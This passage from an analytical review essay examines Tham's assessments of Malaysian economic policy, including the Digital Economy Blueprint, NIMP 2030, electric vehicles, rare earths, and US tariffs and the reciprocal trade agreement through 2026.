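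Tham's own article contains an error in another target. She wrote that the Blueprint aimed to get 87,500 micro, small and medium-sized firms to adopt e-commerce, but the target was 875,000, according to Digital News Asia's *MyDigital Progress Report 2021 paints picture of strong achievements* (2022). Her figure could hardly have been right, since MDEC, the government's digital economy agency, counted 489,958 such firms that had adopted e-commerce under the earlier plan. The correct figure strengthens her argument. If the two counts are comparable, Malaysia was already more than halfway to the target when the Blueprint came out, and a reader couldn't have known that without the baseline. By March 2022 the government reported that it had achieved 83 per cent of the target.

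She also objected to setting the same target for very different industries. Agriculture, construction, manufacturing and selected services all had to raise labour productivity by 30 per cent by 2025. Financial services had about 200 technology start-ups in 2019, while many farmers had poor internet connections and little training in digital tools, and their access to cheap foreign labour made automation less attractive.

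Her other example is less convincing. She said the plan set a target of at least 5,000 start-ups for each of six sectors, or at least 30,000 in all, but the national target was also 5,000. The planners may have repeated the national target in each sector's list, which would be confusing but wouldn't mean that farming had to produce as many start-ups as finance.

Finally, Tham criticised the plan's administration, which had a council, a steering committee, clusters, working groups and strategic management offices. She feared that companies would waste time finding their way through it and that decisions would be slow. The government defended its approach as a way to involve every part of the country. The progress on e-commerce doesn't settle the disagreement, because the pandemic gave shops a strong reason to go online whatever the committees did.

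### Services delivered online

The Digital Free Trade Zone deals in goods that customers order online and receive by plane, ship or truck. Tham (2025), in *Cross-border digitally delivered services in Southeast Asia*, turned to services delivered over the internet, a trade she described as growing amid challenges. Lee (2021), in *Digital Trade in Southeast Asia*, quotes the definitions that international organisations use. Trade is digitally ordered if the buyer places the order over a computer network, and digitally delivered if the seller supplies the service over one. A Malaysian candle that someone in Japan buys on Alibaba is digitally ordered. Drawings that a Malaysian architect emails to a client in Japan are digitally delivered, even if the two agreed on the job in person.

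An architect with a foreign client may need the client's country to recognise a professional qualification or allow data to cross the border. Warehouses and faster customs clearance do not help with either. Tham and Basu Das had found that ASEAN's agreements on recognising qualifications left national laws in place, so an architect registered in one member country could still be subject to another's licensing or work permit rules.

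Estimates of this trade vary with what economists count. Kristina Fong, in Fulcrum's *The DEFA Treads a Fine Line*, put ASEAN's digital services trade at US$473.8 billion in 2022. The OECD's *Digital Trade Review of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* gives US$387 billion for digital trade in the same year, and annual growth of 11 per cent for digitally deliverable services. That category includes any service a seller could supply online, even if the seller didn't, because trade records often don't show how a service reached the customer. Singapore accounted for 72.1 per cent of the region's digital services exports in Fong's figures, so the regional total could grow quickly even if Malaysia's exports hardly changed.

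## Industrial policy and trade with the United States, 2023 to 2026

### An insider's view of NIMP 2030

Tham (2023), in *The Critical Role of Electric Vehicles in Malaysia’s New Industrial Master Plan*, traced the government's wish to reindustrialise to the fall in manufacturing's share of GDP, from 31 per cent in 2000 to about 23 per cent in 2010 and 24 per cent in 2022. NIMP 2030 is meant to raise the share again. Tham knew the plan from the inside because she had served on its taskforce, which disbanded at the launch. She disclosed her part in the work at the start of her Fulcrum assessment, *Malaysia’s New Industrial Master Plan*.

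The plan has four missions: to make more complex products, to adopt digital technology, to move towards net zero emissions, and to safeguard economic security and inclusivity. It sets out 21 strategies and 62 action plans, one of which is to attract leading semiconductor companies to make wafers in Malaysia. The government estimated the plan would need RM95 billion of investment by 2030.

Tham compared the new plan with the previous master plan, which ran from 2006 to 2020, and found six differences. The old plan went industry by industry, while the new one starts from problems that all industries share. Its goals include economic security as well as growth, and it presents Malaysia as a second location for companies that don't want to depend on one country. It has action plans, which the old one lacked, and these match the priorities of other ministries. Coordination matters because Malaysia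 has 28 ministries and the trade ministry, MITI, can't digitalise factories by itself. Individual companies take on "mission-based projects" meant to attract further investment. The plan also discusses how to pay for these measures, including through two new funds.

The sixth difference is a chapter on implementation, which Tham called the Achilles heel of earlier plans. A council under the prime minister meets once a year, a steering committee under the trade minister reviews progress every quarter, and a delivery unit monitors the work and publishes results on a dashboard. Tham's approval of this structure is a little surprising, because she had criticised the Digital Economy Blueprint for having too many strategies and committees.

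Malaysia had a patchy record of carrying out plans, and Tham warned that this one's projects might not attract other private investment. At a webinar that month, according to ISEAS (2023), she also raised the opposite risk, that the plan might crowd out investment. If the state helps one company build a battery plant, for example, suppliers may set up nearby, but a rival may drop plans for its own. Her fellow speaker VGR Chandran thought the plan was better than its predecessor but worried that seven years was too short.

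*Boy toys, sunshine and windmills will not transform Malaysian industry*, a column in Free Malaysia Today, was much less favourable. It called the plan the same old playbook, with new funds that duplicated existing ones and projects that the government had allocated without transparency. It put the RM95 billion at only about 0.75 per cent of GDP a year and said around 90 per cent of it would be private investment that "would have come anyway". It also argued that automating factories contradicted the goal of raising manufacturing employment to 3.3 million.

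Later figures support the columnist's point about scale. Malaysia approved RM707.2 billion of manufacturing projects between 2021 and March 2026, more than 80 per cent of it foreign, according to The Star's *452,726 jobs expected from 5,350 manufacturing projects in Malaysia* (2026). That averages about RM135 billion a year, about ten times the plan's annual RM13.6 billion. But companies don't always carry out approved projects, and the total includes more than two years before the plan began. The figures also don't show which investments would have come without the plan, so the columnist's stronger claim remains unproven.

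The government promised a mid-term review at the end of 2026, but none had appeared in the news by early December. In June, Muhamad (2026), in *NIMP 2030 pacu Malaysia ke arah ekonomi bernilai tinggi*, reported the plan's aims of better technology, skills and products rather than results. The industry federation said in The Star's *FMM* (2026) that manufacturing conditions weakened in the first half of the year. Half a year of weak business is too little evidence to judge a plan for changing what factories make, though it won't have encouraged private investors.

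### Electric cars and their suppliers

Electric vehicles are one of the plan's four new growth areas, along with advanced materials, renewable energy and carbon capture. Tham thought the choice understandable, because carmakers buy from many other industries. She cited an estimate for the G7 economies that an extra dollar of value added in car manufacturing raises total output by about three dollars. The effect is probably smaller in Malaysia, because a factory that assembles imported kits buys much less from domestic suppliers than a German or Japanese carmaker does.

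An earlier policy had failed to bring in electric car factories. From 2014 the government offered tax breaks for "energy-efficient vehicles", but it defined these so broadly that petrol cars could qualify. Carmakers upgraded their petrol models and collected the incentives. NIMP 2030 specifically covers electric vehicles, in five stages: research, batteries, manufacturing, technology services, and end-of-life handling. When Tham wrote, the last two stages had no mission-based projects.

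The manufacturing project was an affordable electric car from Perodua, which had about 39 per cent of the Malaysian car market. All electric cars then cost more than RM100,000. Tham saw this as a way of protecting the two national carmakers, Perodua and Proton, whose cars were cheaper. This protection meant that most Malaysian buyers could afford only petrol cars.

Cheap petrol was another obstacle. The government pays the difference between the pump price and the market price, so the bill rises with the price of oil. In 2022 it reached RM50.8 billion, or 17 per cent of government spending. The government planned to limit the subsidy to poorer households, but Tham pointed out that those households would still have a reason to buy petrol. She wanted to spend the money helping people switch to electric cars, and noted that other countries subsidise their purchase. But a purchase subsidy goes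 to people who can afford a new car, so unless it were very large, it would move money from poor drivers to richer ones.

Her other concern was the electricity grid, which got 81 per cent of its power from coal, oil and gas. She argued that electric cars could cut emissions only if the share of renewables rose drastically. This is too strong, because electric motors waste much less energy than petrol engines, so an electric car can emit less even when its power comes mostly from fossil fuels. A cleaner grid would still make the savings much larger. By June 2026 renewables made up nearly 33 per cent of Malaysia's generating capacity, close to the 2030 target of 35 per cent, according to The Star's *Malaysia nears 2030 renewable energy target ahead of schedule, says Fadillah* (2026). Their share of the electricity produced may be much lower.

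Proton launched its first electric car, the e.Mas7, in December 2024. It cost at least RM105,800, more than twice as much as Perodua's best-selling petrol car, and Proton's partner Geely at first built it in China. In *Malaysia's first home-grown EV sparks debate*, Joseph Sipalan reported that some Malaysians thought it good value, while others dismissed it as an expensive Chinese car with a Proton badge.

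In Fulcrum's *Will Proton's Electric Vehicle Spur New Local Supply Chains* (2025), Tham asked who would make the parts for Proton's electric car. An electric car has no exhaust or fuel system, so it threatens the companies that supply them. It needs batteries and more electronics, which many of Proton's existing suppliers don't make. Proton had taken suppliers to China in July 2024 to meet Geely's suppliers. Tham thought local firms would need foreign partners with money and technology, and would also need to export, since the Malaysian market was too small for them to match Chinese costs.

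She expected new suppliers to emerge slowly and the old ones to survive for some time. The Proton Saga, a petrol car, still cost less than RM50,000, and in one survey 40 per cent of consumers preferred petrol cars and another 20 per cent preferred hybrids. Proton was spending RM1.8 billion on upgrading its main plant and making engines locally. One new line could assemble 180,000 petrol engines a year, which is hard to reconcile with a quick switch to electric cars.

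She had raised the supplier problem when Geely first invested in Proton. Tham (2017) pointed to Chery, another Chinese carmaker, which assembled cars in Malaysia mostly from parts imported from China. The same could happen again. Electric car sales grew in early 2026, mainly because of a new lower-priced Proton model, according to Reccessary's *Can Malaysia localize its EV supply chain while sustaining market growth?* The government was also tightening its rules on local production. In November the Chinese carmaker BYD marked the opening of its own assembly plant in Malaysia. These developments do not answer Tham's question, which depends on the share of each car's value that Malaysian suppliers provide. Both the sales and the new plant could rely largely on imported parts.

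### Rare earths

Electric motors are one reason for Malaysia's interest in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers also use in wind turbines and electronics. A government study in 2019 estimated that the country had 16.1 million tonnes of non-radioactive deposits in ten states, worth over RM809 billion, according to The Star's *Ambition meets reality in rare earths* (2026). This figure doesn't deduct the cost of extracting and processing the metal.

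The government wants Malaysian firms to mine the ore, process it and make magnets from it. In *The Race for Critical Minerals in Malaysia*, Tham (2023) suggested that the federal government could help by enforcing international environmental and social standards for mining. This would restrain reckless mining in the states and attract multinationals that want minerals from responsible mines. In a paper for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute that December, Tham and Rebecca Neo, a research officer there, noted that the government was considering a ban on raw exports to attract processing companies. Nobody was yet discussing how to use the mineral rents, the profit left after miners have covered their costs and earned a normal return.

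By January 2026 she was more doubtful. In Fulcrum's *From Promise to Peril* she wrote that Malaysia lacked the technology and the huge amount of capital it needed to go from mine to magnet. She saw risks to trade, capacity and governance in mining, processing and manufacturing. Reccessary, which republished the article, puts China's share of world production at nearly 60 per cent. A newcomer would therefore have to compete with established Chinese producers while still learning the work.

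Kassim, Zaikariah and Nizam (2025), writing for ISIS Malaysia, on whose board Tham sits, were more hopeful. They estimated that a complete supply chain could add RM91.9 billion to GDP and create 96,900 jobs by 2050. But their estimate assumes that Malaysia overcomes many of the problems Tham worries about, including poor coordination between federal and state governments and an unreliable supply of ore. In February 2026 industry experts told The Star that the most immediate problem was getting licences to explore and mine. Tham's stricter standards might win over foreign buyers, but they could also slow down licensing.

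### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) on 26 October 2025. The United States set a 19 per cent tariff on most Malaysian goods and removed it for 1,711 product categories, which made up about 12 per cent of Malaysia's exports to the United States. In return, Malaysia gave American goods such as chemicals, machinery and cars better access to its market.

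The security provisions caused more trouble. They cover export controls, investment screening and critical minerals, and bind Malaysia more than the United States. For example, Malaysia must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that endangers "essential US interests", according to the ANU Southeast Asia Institute's *Southeast Asia confronts new and uncertain geoeconomic era*. After a strong reaction at home, Malaysia did not ratify the agreement with the United States.

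In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the American tariffs did not authorise them. On 16 March the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void", but he appeared to retreat the next day. Tham wrote in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* that the security provisions arguably still stood because they didn't depend on the emergency law, and that Washington could replace the old tariffs with new ones.

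The United States had already imposed a global tariff of 10 per cent under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. It had also opened investigations under Section 301 of the same act, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalise unfair trade practices. Malaysia was included in two of them, one covering excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies and the other covering forced labour in 60.

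Tham described three possible outcomes. The agreement could survive with new tariffs, Malaysia could negotiate lighter obligations, or the United States could use the investigations to demand more. She recommended that Malaysia show what it had done about forced labour and explain that it wasn't dumping cheap goods. She also recommended that it seek a binding duty to consult before either side acted, and sell more to other countries. She worried most that continuing uncertainty would deter the foreign investors whom NIMP 2030 and the semiconductor industry needed.

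The Democratic Action Party, a member of the governing coalition, defended the agreement in *Understanding Malaysia's Reciprocal Tariff Agreement with the United States*. It agreed that there was nothing balanced about the American approach, but pointed out that every trading partner faced the same treatment, and accused critics of using selective figures. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Malaysia negotiated badly, because a small country facing a unilateral tariff has to compare a lopsided agreement with no agreement. It is a weaker reply to Tham, who wanted to use the court ruling to improve the terms.

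### Forced labour in imported goods

On 2 June 2026 USTR proposed a 10 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods, with some exemptions, because Malaysia did not ban imports made with forced labour. Tham explained in Fulcrum's *Malaysia Should Channel US Trade Representative Section 301 Pressure Into Forced Labour* that Malaysia's existing reforms did not meet the complaint because they dealt only with work inside the country. Malaysia had adopted a national action plan in 2021, ratified an international protocol in 2022 and outlawed forced labour in its employment law from 2023. A Malaysian factory that used no forced labour itself could still be using Chinese electronic parts, Vietnamese rubber or Indonesian palm oil produced under coercion.

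She recommended that MITI quickly legislate the import ban that Malaysia had promised in the ART, as Indonesia had done by ministerial regulation. Customs officers would need training and digital tools to trace and detain suspect goods, and companies would have to check their foreign suppliers. These checks would be hard for small manufacturers, since 40 per cent of small and medium-sized ones had no environmental, social and governance practices. The Vibes' *MITI* (2026) reported that the ministry had rejected the forced-labour allegations but acknowledged a gap in the law. Tham thought MITI was understating the problem, because the United States also wanted evidence of enforcement.

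Her advice assumes that compliance would affect the tariff. *Linking Forced Labor to Trade Competition* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, casts doubt on this by describing the investigations as more likely a pretext for restoring tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. The outcome fits that view. By Tham's account, USTR proposed to penalise all 60 economies it investigated, including the European Union, which has passed its own ban on goods made with forced labour, though the ban does not apply until December 2027. That ban is also the best argument for Tham's advice, because Malaysian exporters will have to comply with it whatever the United States does.

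Tenaganita, a Malaysian group that supports migrant workers, objected that forced labour is a human rights issue first and a trade issue second, in a statement on the website of Aliran, a Malaysian reform group. An import ban might help a rubber tapper in Vietnam, but it does nothing for a migrant in a Malaysian factory whose employer has withheld wages.

### A possible tariff of 28 per cent

The 10 per cent forced-labour tariff was in force by 1 December 2026. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026), the United States may add 18 per cent for excess capacity, for a total of 28 per cent. A few days earlier, Johari had given the American range as 18 to 25 per cent, in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Malaysia has until the end of March 2027 to negotiate and wants to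 keep the total within the 19 per cent in the ART, which would limit the excess-capacity tariff to 9 per cent.

Malaysia is therefore relying on an agreement that its own minister declared void in March and that was still unratified in June. Johari argues that the country should keep the benefit of having signed early (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026). Donald Trump acknowledged the agreement at a summit in Manila on 17 November, according to Astro Awani's *Trump puji kerjasama Anwar, iktiraf perjanjian Malaysia-AS*. Events so far are closest to Tham's first outcome, in which the agreement survives and new tariffs replace the old ones.

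Her recommendation that Malaysia explain it wasn't dumping exports looks less useful now. Johari says the American case also counts inputs that Malaysian factories buy from countries with excess capacity, so a Malaysian exporter can charge a fair price and still be affected. Both tariffs thus affect Malaysia partly because of the parts it imports.

Malaysia has also become more exposed to the American market, despite her advice to diversify. Trade between the two countries rose by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). It rose by 39.6 per cent over the first nine months, to RM378.7 billion, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade surges despite extra tariffs* (2026), so growth must have been far faster after April. Trade has grown despite the tariffs, but some of the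 increase may come from American buyers stocking up before tariffs rise, in which case it won't last.

### Value chains within ASEAN

In a 2026 commentary listed on Fulcrum, Tham also urges ASEAN members to participate more in regional and global value chains, as protection against great-power rivalry and an unstable world economy. A factory with suppliers and customers in several neighbouring countries has more options when one large market raises its tariffs.

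ISIS Malaysia (2026) found that ASEAN's members still mainly assemble goods for the rest of the world, and that less than 15 per cent of the foreign value in their exports comes from elsewhere in the region. Barriers other than tariffs, such as differing product rules, are also more common in ASEAN than they are on average worldwide, which makes it harder for a factory to replace a Chinese supplier with a Thai one.

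The main objection is that a country's position in a global value chain now matters more than whether it takes part, as the Asian Development Bank argues in *Participation in Global Value Chains Is No Longer Enough* (2026). Tham's own research on electronics supports this, since ASEAN's sales to China grew for years while its semiconductors improved little. Spreading more assembly work across more ASEAN countries would leave each with the same small share of the value.

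Regional sourcing would help with only some of the American complaints. Replacing Chinese parts with Thai ones could weaken the charge that Malaysia passes on China's excess capacity. But it would not help with the complaint about forced labour, because the rubber and palm oil that Tham identified as risks already come from Vietnam and Indonesia, both members of ASEAN.
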